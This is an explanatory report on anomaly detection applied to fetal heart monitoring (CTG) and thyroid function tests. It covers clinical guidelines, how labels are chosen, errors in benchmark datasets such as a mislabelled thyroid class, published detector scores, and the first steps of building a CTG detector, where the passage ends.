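# Anomaly detection in fetal heart monitoring and thyroid testing: methods, errors and clinical assurance

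## Fetal heart monitoring, thyroid tests and anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector is a computer program that learns what ordinary data look like and picks out the cases that differ. Banks and network engineers use these programs to detect fraud and intruders, and medical researchers now use them to search patient data for rare conditions.

Two common tests, fetal heart monitoring and thyroid testing, give anomaly detectors very different data. The cardiotocogram (CTG) continuously records a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions for hours. Midwives and obstetricians watch it during labour for signs that the fetus is short of oxygen. Thyroid function tests measure hormones in a blood sample and produce two or three numbers, which doctors use to find a thyroid gland that makes too little or too much hormone.

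### What a CTG records

Most CTGs come from two sensors strapped to the mother's abdomen. One uses ultrasound to detect the fetal heart's movement, and the other detects contractions. If the signal is poor, staff can attach an electrode to the baby's scalp instead. Nearly 90% of pregnant patients in the United States have electronic monitoring in labour, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (Mercer, Caughey and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG).

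Staff read five features from the trace. The baseline is the average heart rate over about ten minutes, leaving out temporary rises and falls, and 110 to 160 beats a minute is normal. Variability is the fluctuation around that baseline, normally 5 to 25 beats a minute from top to bottom. An acceleration is a temporary rise of about 15 beats a minute or more, lasting at least 15 seconds, and a deceleration is a fall of similar size and length. Contractions are the fifth feature, and their timing matters because a deceleration that begins and ends with a contraction has a different cause from one that lags behind it.

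Each contraction squeezes the blood vessels in the wall of the uterus, so less oxygen crosses the placenta until the muscle relaxes. The International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO, 2024), whose expert panel agreed on its guideline in 2015, puts the recovery time at up to 90 seconds in spontaneous labour. It averages 138 seconds when staff are strengthening the contractions with the drug oxytocin. Contractions that come too close together do not leave the fetus enough time to recover.

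Almost every fetus has some drop in blood oxygen during labour and copes with it. If the shortage continues, the cells switch to making energy without oxygen, which yields about a nineteenth as much and produces lactic acid. The acid spreads into the blood, a state called metabolic acidaemia. Doctors can confirm it only after birth, from blood in the umbilical artery. They usually define it as a pH below 7.00 and a base deficit above 12 mmol/L (a measure of how far acid has used up the blood's capacity to neutralise it). Even with these readings, most babies recover quickly, but a few develop neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function that can end in death or lasting disability.

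The heart rate reflects all this because the fetal brain controls it through nerves that speed the heart and nerves that slow it. When something presses on the umbilical cord, the fetus's blood pressure jumps and a pressure reflex slows the heart abruptly. This appears on the trace as a sharp V, called a "variable" deceleration. Most decelerations in labour are of this kind, and they seldom indicate serious oxygen shortage unless they become long or change shape. Low oxygen acts more slowly, through chemical sensors, and produces a "late" deceleration, which starts more than 20 seconds after the contraction starts and outlasts it. Stress hormones may then raise the baseline heart rate, and variability decreases once the brain is short of oxygen.

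The order of events also matters. If a trace starts out normal, FIGO considers it very unlikely that oxygen shortage will reduce its variability without decelerations and a rising baseline occurring first or at the same time. A flat stretch with neither has other likely explanations, such as fetal deep sleep, which can last up to 50 minutes, or a sedating drug given to the mother. A fast baseline most often comes from the mother's fever. A program given only ten minutes of trace therefore lacks much of the information an obstetrician would use.

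### How guidelines sort the traces

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2022) asks staff to grade four of the features as white, amber or red. The limits for these grades apply only during labour.

| Feature | White | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Fewer than 5 in 10 minutes | 5 or more in 10 minutes, or any lasting 2 minutes | (no red grade) |
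| Baseline, beats a minute | Stable at 110–160 | 100–109, a rise of 20 or more, or impossible to determine | Below 100 or above 160 |
| Variability, beats a minute | 5–25 | Below 5 for 30–50 minutes, or above 25 for up to 10 minutes | Below 5 for over 50 minutes, above 25 for over 10 minutes, or a smooth "sinusoidal" wave |
| Decelerations | None, early, or variable without worrying characteristics | Variable with worrying characteristics: under 30 minutes if repetitive, over 30 if not | The same, repetitive for over 30 minutes; any late deceleration; any single fall lasting 3 minutes |

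"Worrying" characteristics of decelerations include lasting over a minute or recovering slowly, and "repetitive" decelerations occur with more than half of contractions. A trace is normal if all four features are white, suspicious if one is amber, and pathological if one is red or two are amber. Accelerations are generally a good sign but are not graded.

FIGO uses the same three words with different limits. ACOG uses numbered categories, where I is normal, III is abnormal and II is everything else. A trace is Category III if it shows the sinusoidal wave, or if it has no variability together with a slow baseline, recurrent late decelerations or recurrent variable decelerations. Fewer than 1% of traces meet these criteria.

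These differences change how a trace is classified. A baseline of 165 with no other abnormality is pathological under NICE, suspicious under FIGO and Category II under ACOG. Late decelerations with most contractions for 20 minutes, with normal variability, are also pathological under NICE, but they would not be under FIGO until 30 minutes had passed, and ACOG would leave the trace in Category II. The rules also change over time. NICE's *Update information* (2022) records that in November 2025 the institute removed late decelerations from the amber grade and made them red whatever their duration, because of their association with oxygen shortage.

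None of the three systems is presented as a way to diagnose acidaemia. A normal trace is strong reassurance, since FIGO knows of no documented oxygen shortage shortly after one. An abnormal trace is much weaker evidence, because a large share of babies with suspicious or pathological traces turn out to be fine, and experts often disagree about which traces belong in those categories. A strict definition of "abnormal" can also miss most cases. Mercer and colleagues describe a single-centre comparison in which Category III detected only 12% of acidaemia cases, while the top grades of a five-colour system detected 79%. That study had just 24 cases of acidaemia, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is wide.

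### Thyroid hormone and its feedback loop

The thyroid is a gland in the neck whose hormones set the pace of metabolism. A feedback loop controls its output. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that prompts the pituitary gland to release thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). TSH stimulates the thyroid to make thyroxine (T4) and a smaller amount of the more active hormone T3. The brain converts T4 into T3, which suppresses the release of TSH. When the thyroid begins to fail, T4 falls, the suppression weakens and TSH rises. Nearly all T4 in the blood is bound to proteins, which makes it inactive, so laboratories usually measure the tiny unbound part, free T4.

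TSH is such a useful test because the loop amplifies changes in free T4. In *Signal Amplification in the HPT Axis*, Jing, Moyd and Zhang (2026) review human studies in which TSH falls 50-fold to more than 100-fold when free T4 doubles. They express this as a gain *n* = log₂(*X*), where *X* is the fold change in TSH for each doubling of free T4. A 64-fold change gives *n* = 6.

As a rough example, suppose the gain is a constant 6 and a patient's free T4 falls by 15%, from 1.3 to 1.1 ng/dL. TSH then rises by a factor of 1/0.85⁶, or about 2.7, which would take it from 2.0 to 5.3 mIU/L. The reference ranges in *Harnessing AI for Hypothyroidism Monitoring Using Wearable-Derived Heart Rate Data* are 0.89 to 1.78 for free T4 and 0.3 to 4.0 for TSH, so the patient's free T4 is still normal but their TSH is already too high. Doctors call this subclinical hypothyroidism, a category that exists because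 a small fall in free T4 produces a much larger proportional rise in TSH.

| Pattern | TSH | Free T4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal function | Normal | Normal |
| Overt hypothyroidism | High | Low |
| Subclinical hypothyroidism | High | Normal |
| Overt hyperthyroidism | Low | High |
| Subclinical hyperthyroidism | Low | Normal |
| Hypothyroidism from pituitary disease | Low, normal or sometimes high | Low |

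TSH alone can miss the condition in the last row. A damaged pituitary cannot respond properly to falling T4, so TSH may be in the normal range while the patient is short of hormone. *Thyroid Function Testing in Hospitalized Patients* warns that TSH alone is then not enough for a diagnosis. Yet for most adults, the NICE thyroid guideline suggests measuring TSH first and adding free T4 only if TSH is out of range. Doctors should request both tests from the start if they suspect pituitary disease. If nobody suspects it, the laboratory may never measure free T4, and software then has no abnormal result to detect.

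The table is also a simplification. TSH can rise as high as 20 mIU/L while someone recovers from an unrelated illness, then return to normal by itself. The reference range also describes a population, so it is an imperfect guide to what is normal for one person. Spencer (2025), in *Assay of Thyroid Hormone and Related Substances*, cites healthy volunteers whose TSH varied by only about 0.5 mIU/L over a year of monthly tests. For someone like that, a rise from 1.0 to 3.5 mIU/L is a large change, though both results are in the normal range. *Clinical thyroidology* rejects the two-test scheme entirely, on the grounds that it ignores symptoms and where a patient's free T4 falls within the normal range. That is a minority position, but the criticism of ranges has some merit.

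### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Most medical prediction software is a classifier. Its builders label past cases with the right answer and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels. In a typical example described in *Smart Pregnancy* (Correia, Mascarenhas and Mascarenhas, 2025), Park and colleagues trained a neural network on 124,777 CTG recordings to predict a cord blood pH below 7.05. Such a program's output reflects how closely a new trace resembles those of babies born with acidaemia.

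An anomaly detector works without examples of the disease. Its output, the anomaly score, measures how far a case lies from the usual run of cases. The builders choose a threshold, and any case that scores above it gets a flag, a signal that somebody should look. (Usage varies. Gebeyehu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, apply the phrase "anomaly detection" to any search for a small subgroup, classifiers included.)

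Some detectors learn from unlabelled data, with sick and healthy patients mixed together. If each patient's thyroid result is plotted as a dot, with TSH on one axis and free T4 on the other, most dots fall in one dense cloud. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from each dot to those closest to it and gives isolated dots a high score. Clustering detectors flag dots that belong to no group, or only to a very small one. The patient with pituitary disease has an unremarkable TSH, but its combination with a low free T4 isolates the dot, so either method could find it. Both methods depend on ill patients being few and scattered. In a thyroid clinic's records, hypothyroid patients are common and have similar results, so they would form a dense cloud of their own and score as ordinary.

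The alternative is to train on normal cases only, which researchers call one-class learning. The program learns a boundary around the normal cases and flags whatever falls outside it. This requires no examples of the disease, but somebody still has to decide which training cases are normal. If a few ill patients are included by mistake, the boundary expands to include others like them. The detector will also always flag healthy cases of a kind that was missing from the training data.

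Both approaches are attractive because abnormal cases are rare. In the 117 studies that Gebeyehu and colleagues reviewed, the abnormal group made up a median of 7.9% of the data, and in the most extreme case 0.045%. At 0.045%, 10,000 records contain thousands of normal cases but only four or five abnormal ones, far too few to teach a classifier what the condition looks like. A detector might also respond to dangers that a classifier trained on acidaemia was not trained to recognise, such as the sinusoidal wave on a CTG, which is rare and can mean severe fetal anaemia.

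### Unusual is not ill, and common is not healthy

An anomaly score measures distance from the usual. Doctors want to know about illness, and the two come apart in both directions.

An anomaly detector would be right to classify the following cases as unusual, but flagging them would not help the patients. NICE describes early decelerations, which coincide with a contraction, as "uncommon, benign". In a rare but healthy pattern, a fetus that is wide awake produces so many accelerations that the baseline becomes hard to find. In thyroid testing, some people inherit a form of the blood protein albumin that binds T4 unusually tightly. Their thyroid function is normal, but most routine free T4 tests read falsely high, and Spencer notes that doctors who don't recognise the condition may treat them for an overactive thyroid.

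The reverse error, in which a problematic trace passes as normal, is harder to notice. Late in labour, an external sensor sometimes picks up the mother's pulse instead of the baby's heart, and her pulse may by then have risen into the normal fetal range. The trace can then look ordinary while carrying no information about the fetus. Mercer and colleagues infer from a study they cite that this may happen in roughly 8% of recordings during the pushing stage. A detector could also learn a dangerous pattern as normal. FIGO names overly frequent contractions as the most frequent cause of fetal oxygen shortage, but in a hospital that uses a lot of oxytocin, they could be so common that a detector trained on its archive would treat them as normal.

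An unlabelled archive can't supply medical knowledge, so that knowledge has to come from the choice of training cases, the choice of features that the program measures or the person who reviews the flags.

### Counting the errors

Somebody has to check any method's flags against the truth, or against the reference standard, which is the finding that researchers agree to treat as the truth. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the condition.

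| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 (false alarms) | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 (misses) | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected patients whom the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of unaffected patients whom it does not flag, here 882 of 980, also 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 18 of 116, or about 16%. PPV would be lower if the condition were rarer.

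Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the program gets right, is 900 in 1,000. Accuracy is misleading for rare events, because a program that never flagged anybody would get 980 right and still be useless, having missed all 20 cases. It also counts misses and false alarms equally, although they do different harm. Only three of the 117 studies in Gebeyehu and colleagues' review considered what these errors would mean for patients.

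Unlike the figures above, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on where the builders set the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen affected patient scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one. The 1,000 patients above form 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one affected and one unaffected patient. If the affected patient has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Park's CTG network reached 0.89 on data like its training data and 0.72 on outside data, where it put more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. The AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a ward would face in a night, because that depends on the threshold and on how many of the patients are ill.

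### Time and reversibility

If the fetal heart rate drops during labour and stays low for three minutes, NICE guidance is for staff to call an obstetrician urgently and prepare for an immediate birth. If the heart rate hasn't recovered by nine minutes, they deliver the baby, or earlier if there are other significant risks. Most abnormal traces allow more time, and turning the mother on her side or stopping the oxytocin often corrects the problem. A caesarean carries risks for mother and baby and is irreversible, and staff can't find out afterwards whether the baby would have been fine without it.

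A thyroid result rarely requires an urgent decision. The body holds a large reserve of thyroxine, so little changes from one day to the next. If symptoms worsen or new ones appear, NICE advises waiting at least six weeks from the last test before repeating it. For adults with subclinical hypothyroidism, it suggests considering treatment once TSH has reached 10 mIU/L on two occasions three months apart. Below that level, an adult under 65 with symptoms and two raised results may try the replacement hormone levothyroxine for six months and stop if it doesn't help. A false alarm at the first test will usually cause the patient some worry and lead to a second blood sample.

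## Deciding what counts as abnormal

Researchers can count a detector's misses only after someone has decided which cases had the condition. The same program, run on the same recordings, can look excellent or nearly useless depending on whose judgment the researchers treat as correct.

### Three ways to label a CTG

Researchers can label a CTG by what experts see in the trace, by how acidic the baby's cord blood is at birth, or by whether the baby suffers a brain injury.

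Expert readings are the easiest labels to get, because a few obstetricians can classify an archive of old traces without knowing how the babies fared. But experts often disagree, especially about pathological traces, which matter most. *Inconsistencies in classification by experts of cardiotocograms and subsequent clinical decision* (Ayres-de-Campos et al., 1999) reported 62% agreement on normal traces, 42% on suspicious ones and only 25% on pathological ones. *Agreement on intrapartum cardiotocogram recordings between expert obstetricians* (Hruban et al., 2015), in which nine experienced obstetricians judged 634 recordings from labour, reported agreement of 57% for the normal class, 41% for the pathological class and 48% overall. Researchers usually respond by taking a majority vote or asking the experts for a consensus, which gives every trace a single label but doesn't make the doubtful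 ones any more certain.

Cord blood pH is a laboratory measurement, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But it reflects the baby's condition at birth, not during the earlier hours that the trace covers. If staff see a dangerous trace and deliver the baby quickly, the pH may well be normal. The trace then enters the archive as normal, even though the staff were right to act, and a detector's flag on it counts as a false alarm.

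Somebody also has to choose the cut-off, since not every study uses the usual pH of 7.00. The choice changes how many recordings count as abnormal in the CTU-UHB database, which the Czech Technical University in Prague and University Hospital Brno released in 2014. It holds 552 recordings from single pregnancies of at least 37 weeks, which its builders selected from 9,164 made at the Brno hospital between 2010 and 2012. Each recording covers up to the last 90 minutes before birth, with the heart rate and contractions sampled four times a second, and comes with the baby's cord-blood results and Apgar scores (a quick rating of a newborn's condition). Counting a pH of 7.05 or lower as abnormal gives 44 abnormal recordings (8%), while counting anything below 7.15 gives 105 (19%). Because the builders selected the recordings, neither percentage is the hospital's true rate.

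Brain injury is the outcome everybody wants to prevent, but it is rare. Most estimates of neonatal encephalopathy are between one and three cases per 1,000 births. At two per 1,000, a database the size of CTU-UHB would contain about one case, and a study would need about 50,000 births to include 100 cases. The injury can also come from an infection, a stroke or a genetic disorder, in which case the trace may have contained no warning sign for a detector to find.

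A detector's measured accuracy depends on which of these labels it is tested against. Hruban and colleagues compared the obstetricians' majority verdict with cord blood pH and found that the majority identified only 27% of the babies with a low pH, at a specificity of 89%. There were few such babies, so the 95% confidence interval for the 27% is wide, from 16% to 42%. A detector that copied the majority verdict perfectly would have an AUROC of 1.00 when tested against that verdict but only 0.58 when tested against pH, which is not much better than guessing. The second figure is the average of the detector's sensitivity and specificity, (0.27 + 0.89) / 2, which is how AUROC works out for any program that only answers yes or no.

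How to define abnormal depends on what the developers want to claim. Expert labels are reasonable if the program is meant to read traces as consistently as a good panel would. A claim that it finds babies in danger needs labels based on an outcome. Acidaemia is probably the most workable one, because only the largest archives contain enough cases of brain injury.

### One set of CTG labels, two benchmarks

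A benchmark is a shared data set that researchers use to compare methods. The two CTG benchmarks generally used for anomaly detection have only expert labels. Both come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Cardiotocography*, a public set of 2,126 recordings. Software measured the features of each trace, and three expert obstetricians agreed on its label.

*Cardiotocography* (Marques de Sá, Bernardes and Ayers de Campos, 2015) lists the measurements for each recording, including the baseline, the number of accelerations and contractions per second, the percentage of time with abnormal short-term variability, and the shape of the histogram of heart rates. Each recording becomes a single row of numbers, so the order of events is lost. The list doesn't include cord pH or any information about the baby after birth.

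The experts classed 1,655 recordings as normal, 295 as suspect and 176 as pathological. The two benchmarks treat the suspect recordings differently.

ODDS, a collection of outlier data sets at Stony Brook University, discards the suspect traces. Its "Cardio" set has 1,831 recordings, of which the 176 pathological ones are the anomalies. The curators describe the pathological class as "downsampled to 176 points", meaning that they kept only a sample of it, but UCI's original data has only 176 pathological recordings. "Cardio" includes all of them and all 1,655 normal recordings. Its anomaly rate of 9.6% is higher than the 8.3% in the full data only because ODDS removed the suspect traces.

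Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) made the opposite choice and counted every trace outside the normal class as an outlier in its *Cardiotocography* dataset. That should give 471 anomalies in 2,126 recordings, but the benchmark version has 466 in 2,114. Seven normal and five abnormal recordings are missing, most likely because somebody removed duplicate rows. Traces classed as suspect make up more than three-fifths of the remaining anomalies.

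Almost every recording in Cardio is therefore also in Cardiotocography, so a detector that does well on both has been tested on only one group of babies.

### Which thyroid patients count as abnormal

The thyroid benchmarks also share a source, a set of 7,200 patients referred to a clinic by their doctors. The UCI Machine Learning Repository stores it as 3,772 training cases and 3,428 test cases. According to a readme file reproduced on OpenML, another public repository, the person who supplied the data got it from the car maker Daimler-Benz. Each patient's record has 15 yes-or-no entries and six numbers (age and five thyroid measurements), but the benchmarks keep only the numbers. The discarded entries include whether the patient takes thyroxine, which a doctor would want to know before interpreting a TSH result.

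The three classes in the readme are "normal (not hypothyroid)", "hyperfunction" and "subnormal functioning". For its "Thyroid" benchmark, ODDS used the 3,772 training cases, labelled the 93 patients in the hyperfunction class as anomalies and counted the subnormal class as normal. "Annthyroid" uses all 7,200 patients and, according to OpenML's *Annthyroid* (2017), treats the 534 patients in the two disease classes as anomalies.

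"Hyperfunction" ought to mean an overactive thyroid, but Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004), in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding*, describe the 93 patients with that label as having primary hypothyroidism, an underactive gland. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong. They describe the subnormal class as having compensated hypothyroidism, an older name for the subclinical form.

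The readme itself points towards hypothyroidism. It defines the task as finding out "whether a patient referred to the clinic is hypothyroid", which leaves no obvious place for a hyperthyroid class. It then says that a good classifier must beat 92% accuracy because 92% of the patients "are not hyperthyroid". The writer evidently meant "hypothyroid", since 92% is roughly the share of the normal class, which the readme has just defined as "not hypothyroid".

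A related file supports the same conclusion. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan deposited six thyroid databases at Irvine in 1987, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *General Description of Thyroid Disease Databases and Related Files*. His hypothyroid data also cover 3,772 patients: 95 with primary hypothyroidism, 194 with compensated hypothyroidism, 2 with a secondary form and 3,481 with none. The classes in the disputed training file contain 93, 191 and 3,488 patients. According to the readme in OpenML, its data differ from Quinlan's, but classes of such similar sizes are unlikely to describe opposite diseases.

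The hormone values show that "hyperfunction" is a mistake carried over into the benchmarks. An overactive thyroid suppresses TSH, but the simple rules that Duch and colleagues extracted from these data identify the 93 patients with this label by a high TSH and a low free thyroxine index (an older estimate of free T4), which is the pattern of overt hypothyroidism. In the subnormal class, TSH is high and the index is not low, which is the pattern of subclinical hypothyroidism.

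The confusion over class names has spread widely. LMU's *Annthyroid* describes the set as "medical data on hypothyroidism" but keeps the class name "hyperfunction". KEEL, a Spanish data repository, numbers the classes as normal (1), hyperthyroidism (2) and hypothyroidism (3). In the original file class 3 is the normal one, so anyone who applied KEEL's numbering to it would conclude that more than nine in ten patients were hypothyroid.

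| Benchmark | Cases | Anomalies | Counted as abnormal | Counted as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardio | 1,831 | 176 (9.6%) | Pathological traces | Normal traces (suspect ones left out) |
| Cardiotocography | 2,114 | 466 (22.0%) | Suspect and pathological traces | Normal traces |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 93 (2.5%) | Overt hypothyroidism | Normal function and subclinical hypothyroidism |
| Annthyroid | 7,200 | 534 (7.4%) | Overt and subclinical hypothyroidism | Normal function |

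In the Thyroid benchmark, 191 of the 284 hypothyroid patients, about two in three, count as normal. Flagging one of them is a false alarm in Thyroid but a correct detection in Annthyroid. A detector trained only on Thyroid's "normal" cases also learns to treat a raised TSH with a normal free T4 as normal.

ODDS made the 93 patients the outliers because theirs was "a clear minority class", not for a medical reason. There is also a medical case for labelling patients this way, since many people with subclinical hypothyroidism need only a repeat test, and a laboratory might want alerts only for patients who clearly need treatment.

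### What detectors scored in 2026

All four sets are in ADBench, a 2022 collection of 57 data sets that researchers still routinely use to test new detectors. Scores depend heavily on the training data. Some researchers train a detector on normal cases only, while others leave the anomalies in, unlabelled and at their usual rate, which is closer to what a hospital would have if nobody had checked its archive. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (October 2026) uses both settings on 47 of the 57 sets.

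Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja (2026), in *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown*, also used both and published a score for every data set. Their detector, TACTIC, is a neural network trained to detect anomalies in artificially generated data. Given a new table of patients, it estimates how likely each one is to be anomalous, without further training. They compared it with 16 other detectors, three of which are in the table below. uTabPFN adapts TabPFN, a network built for ordinary prediction, to estimate how probable a patient's combination of values is. An isolation forest, from 2008, repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to cases that are separated from the rest after few splits. The local outlier factor (LOF), from 2000, compares the density of cases around a given case with the density around its neighbours.

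The figures are AUROCs, averaged over five runs. The first number in each cell is for training on normal cases only, and the second is for training with anomalies mixed in.

| Detector | Cardio | Cardiotocography | Thyroid | Annthyroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACTIC | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.76 |
| uTabPFN | 0.90 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| Isolation forest | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.82 |
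| LOF | 0.95 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.70 |

(TACTIC comes in two versions, one for each kind of training data, and the table shows the matching one.)

TACTIC had the best average over the 38 data sets in the study, but on these four the older isolation forest did better in both settings. The choice of labels also affects the scores more than the choice of detector. Every method in the table scored higher on Cardio than on Cardiotocography, and higher on Thyroid than on Annthyroid, however it was trained. In each pair, the easier benchmark is the one that leaves out the milder cases or counts them as normal.

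Mixing anomalies into the training data reduced performance most on Cardiotocography, where they make up 22% of the cases. uTabPFN's score fell to 0.41, which is worse than random. When abnormal traces are that common, a detector that looks for improbable values is unlikely to flag them. On Thyroid, where only one patient in 40 counts as abnormal, uTabPFN lost just three points.

Other studies show that a score can depend as much on the set-up as on the method. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that is trained on normal cases only and looks for broken relationships between measurements. It did very well on data sets with many features. On the four medical data sets it scored 0.85 for Cardio, 0.71 for Cardiotocography, 0.88 for Thyroid and 0.82 for Annthyroid. The Thyroid result put it last of 26 methods. For comparison, Lu and colleagues cite a score of 0.62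 from an earlier paper for the plain nearest-neighbour detector on Cardiotocography. Marszałek and colleagues got 0.80 from a nearest-neighbour detector on the same benchmark, also trained on normal cases only. The two groups must have prepared the data or set up the method differently, and that changed the score more than most new detectors do.

In *LLM as Detector*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a large language model, Google's Gemini 3.0, a summary of the normal cases and had it write a scoring program. The programs averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on 12 purely numerical data sets, including Thyroid and Annthyroid, level with or slightly above the best older methods.

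A few labelled anomalies can change which method works best. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes all four medical sets in a test where the detector is given eight labelled anomalies. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of labels and compared methods by their average AUCPR over ADBench's tables. AUCPR averages PPV over all levels of sensitivity. With 1% of the anomalies labelled, the best specialised detector scored 0.56 and CatBoost, an ordinary classifier, scored 0.52. With 10% labelled, which would be nine patients in the Thyroid benchmark, CatBoost led by 0.72 to 0.69. These averages cover many kinds of data and may not hold for thyroid tests, but they suggest that a clinic with even a few confirmed cases should try a classifier as well.

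### What a high score shows

Cardio leaves out the suspect traces, which staff find hardest to judge, so even an AUROC of 0.97 on this dataset would not show that a detector is close to clinically useful.

The two CTG benchmarks together allow a rough estimate of how a detector handles them. The best result on Cardiotocography in the study by Marszałek and colleagues came from a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal cases. It scored 0.84 there and 0.97 on Cardio. With normal cases only, it trains on nearly the same traces in both benchmarks, so the difference must come almost entirely from the suspect traces. These make up about 63% of the anomalies in Cardiotocography, and pathological traces make up the other 37%. AUROC is an average over pairs, so if *x* is the score for suspect traces alone, then

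0.84 = 0.37 × 0.97 + 0.63 × *x*

and *x* is about 0.76. The detector would put a suspect trace below a normal one in roughly a quarter of pairs.

Even a perfect score would show only that the software agreed with the consensus of three obstetricians. They looked at the same traces that the software measured, so the score can't show whether the flagged babies were short of oxygen. The thyroid labels are circular in a similar way, because the diagnosis follows largely from the hormone values that the detector receives. A good result there means that the detector has roughly reproduced the laboratory's rules without being given them.

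A high AUROC can also coexist with a poor set of flags. Marszałek and colleagues report a second measure, F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

On the Thyroid dataset, the isolation forest's F1 was 0.63 when it was trained only on normal cases and 0.38 when the training data included anomalies, although its AUROC was at least 0.98 both times. The threshold probably explains the lower F1. By default, PyOD, the library that supplied the isolation forest, sets the threshold so that a tenth of the training cases exceed it, but only 2.5% of these patients count as abnormal. Even with a perfect ranking, about three in four flags would be false and F1 would be close to 0.40. In a clinic with a smaller proportion of abnormal patients, an even larger share of flags would be false.

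A perfect score can indicate a problem with the data. In OpenML's copy of the CTG data from Marques de Sá and colleagues, the task is to predict which of ten heart-rate patterns the experts saw. A basic decision tree makes no errors, probably because the input includes ten yes-or-no columns, apparently one for each pattern, that reveal the answer.

### Why MacrOData's builders wanted more data sets

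Four medical benchmarks from two sources are limited evidence, and the wider collection has similar problems. In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue that ADBench's 57 data sets are too few to show reliably which detector is better. With so few, a method can score higher because it happens to suit several of them. Researchers' choices about which data sets to include and how to tune each method can also change the ranking.

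Some of the 57 datasets add little information. Ding and colleagues call Cardio and Cardiotocography near-duplicates, and the two do share recordings. They call Thyroid "trivial" because most methods exceed an AUROC of 0.90 on it, as did at least 13 of the 17 detectors that Marszałek and colleagues tested. Two of their other criticisms are less well supported. They list the breast-cancer datasets BreastW and Mammography as near-duplicates, but BreastW has 683 cases and nine features, while Mammography has 11,183 cases and six features. They also fault Thyroid for having five features where the UCI version has six, but the tables in both the TACTIC and uLEAD-TabPFN papers list six.

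Three methods had done about equally well on ADBench: the plain nearest-neighbour detector, a 2024 method based on the mathematics of diffusion (the gradual addition of random noise to data), and a neural network trained only on artificial data. Ding and colleagues worked through the equations and found that the three have much in common. A version of the diffusion method ranks cases by their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours, which is an old technique derived in a new way. The neural network had learned from artificial anomalies that were ordinary data points with extra random spread. All three are therefore good at finding cases that lie far out in many measurements at once. Ding and colleagues argue that if such methods do best on ADBench, its anomalies are probably mostly of that kind.

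This is inferred from which methods perform best, so it is not conclusive. But it matters for medicine because some important abnormalities, such as the hormone pattern of pituitary disease, show only in the combination of values. A detector that can find these abnormalities gains little on a benchmark full of extreme cases.

MacrOData, the replacement, has 2,446 data sets in three parts. The builders made OddBench by searching half of a collection of 627 million web tables for columns with entries such as "fraud", "failure" or "defect". They inspected 2,907 candidates by hand and kept 790. OvRBench has 856 sets converted from ordinary classification tasks, and SynBench has 800 artificial ones. The builders keep the test labels for 200 of the real data sets secret so that nobody can tune a detector to them.

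The ranking changes on the larger collection, where the isolation forest, which did so well on Thyroid, came 12th of 14 methods by average rank. OutFormer, a neural network pretrained on artificial data, came first, narrowly ahead of EGMM, a much slower ensemble method. These results are better evidence about general-purpose detectors than ADBench could provide, and are probably a good starting point for choosing a method to try on patient data.

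OddBench and OvRBench are no better than ODDS as evidence about patients. OddBench includes only data sets on which an ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.60. This rule is a sensible way to exclude meaningless labels, but it would also exclude a set of CTG measurements that really could not predict brain injury, and a hospital would need to know that they could not. In OvRBench, the largest class in each converted web table is treated as normal, and the anomalies are drawn from the other classes. The outliers in the ODDS Thyroid benchmark were chosen in much the same way, and 191 patients with an underactive thyroid were counted as normal.

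## Building a detector for fetal heart traces

The CTG benchmarks provide each recording as a row of measurements that have already been calculated. A monitor on a labour ward instead produces a heart rate four times a second, or about 115,000 values in an eight-hour labour, and some values are missing or wrong. To turn these values into a score, a detector cleans the signal, cuts it into windows, summarises each window as a set of numbers, scores each window and combines the scores over the labour.

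### Cleaning the signal

Many errors arise because an ultrasound monitor works out the heart rate from the interval at which the signal from the moving heart repeats. If it misses every other beat, it halves the rate, so a healthy 140 beats per minute appears as an alarming 70. If it counts each beat twice, it doubles the rate, and a dangerous 70 appears as a healthy 140. The sensor can also pick up the mother's pulse. *The proportion of birth asphyxia associated with maternal heart rate artifact* (Oppenheimer, Colussi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produced falsely reassuring traces in more than a third of its birth asphyxia cases. Isolated spikes are also common, and the signal disappears when the sensor slips.

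A scalp electrode avoids some of these problems because it detects the electrical signal of each heartbeat. But staff can attach one only after the membranes have ruptured and the cervix has opened far enough (Varisco, Steyde and colleagues, *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia*, 2026). Most traces therefore come from ultrasound and need cleaning.

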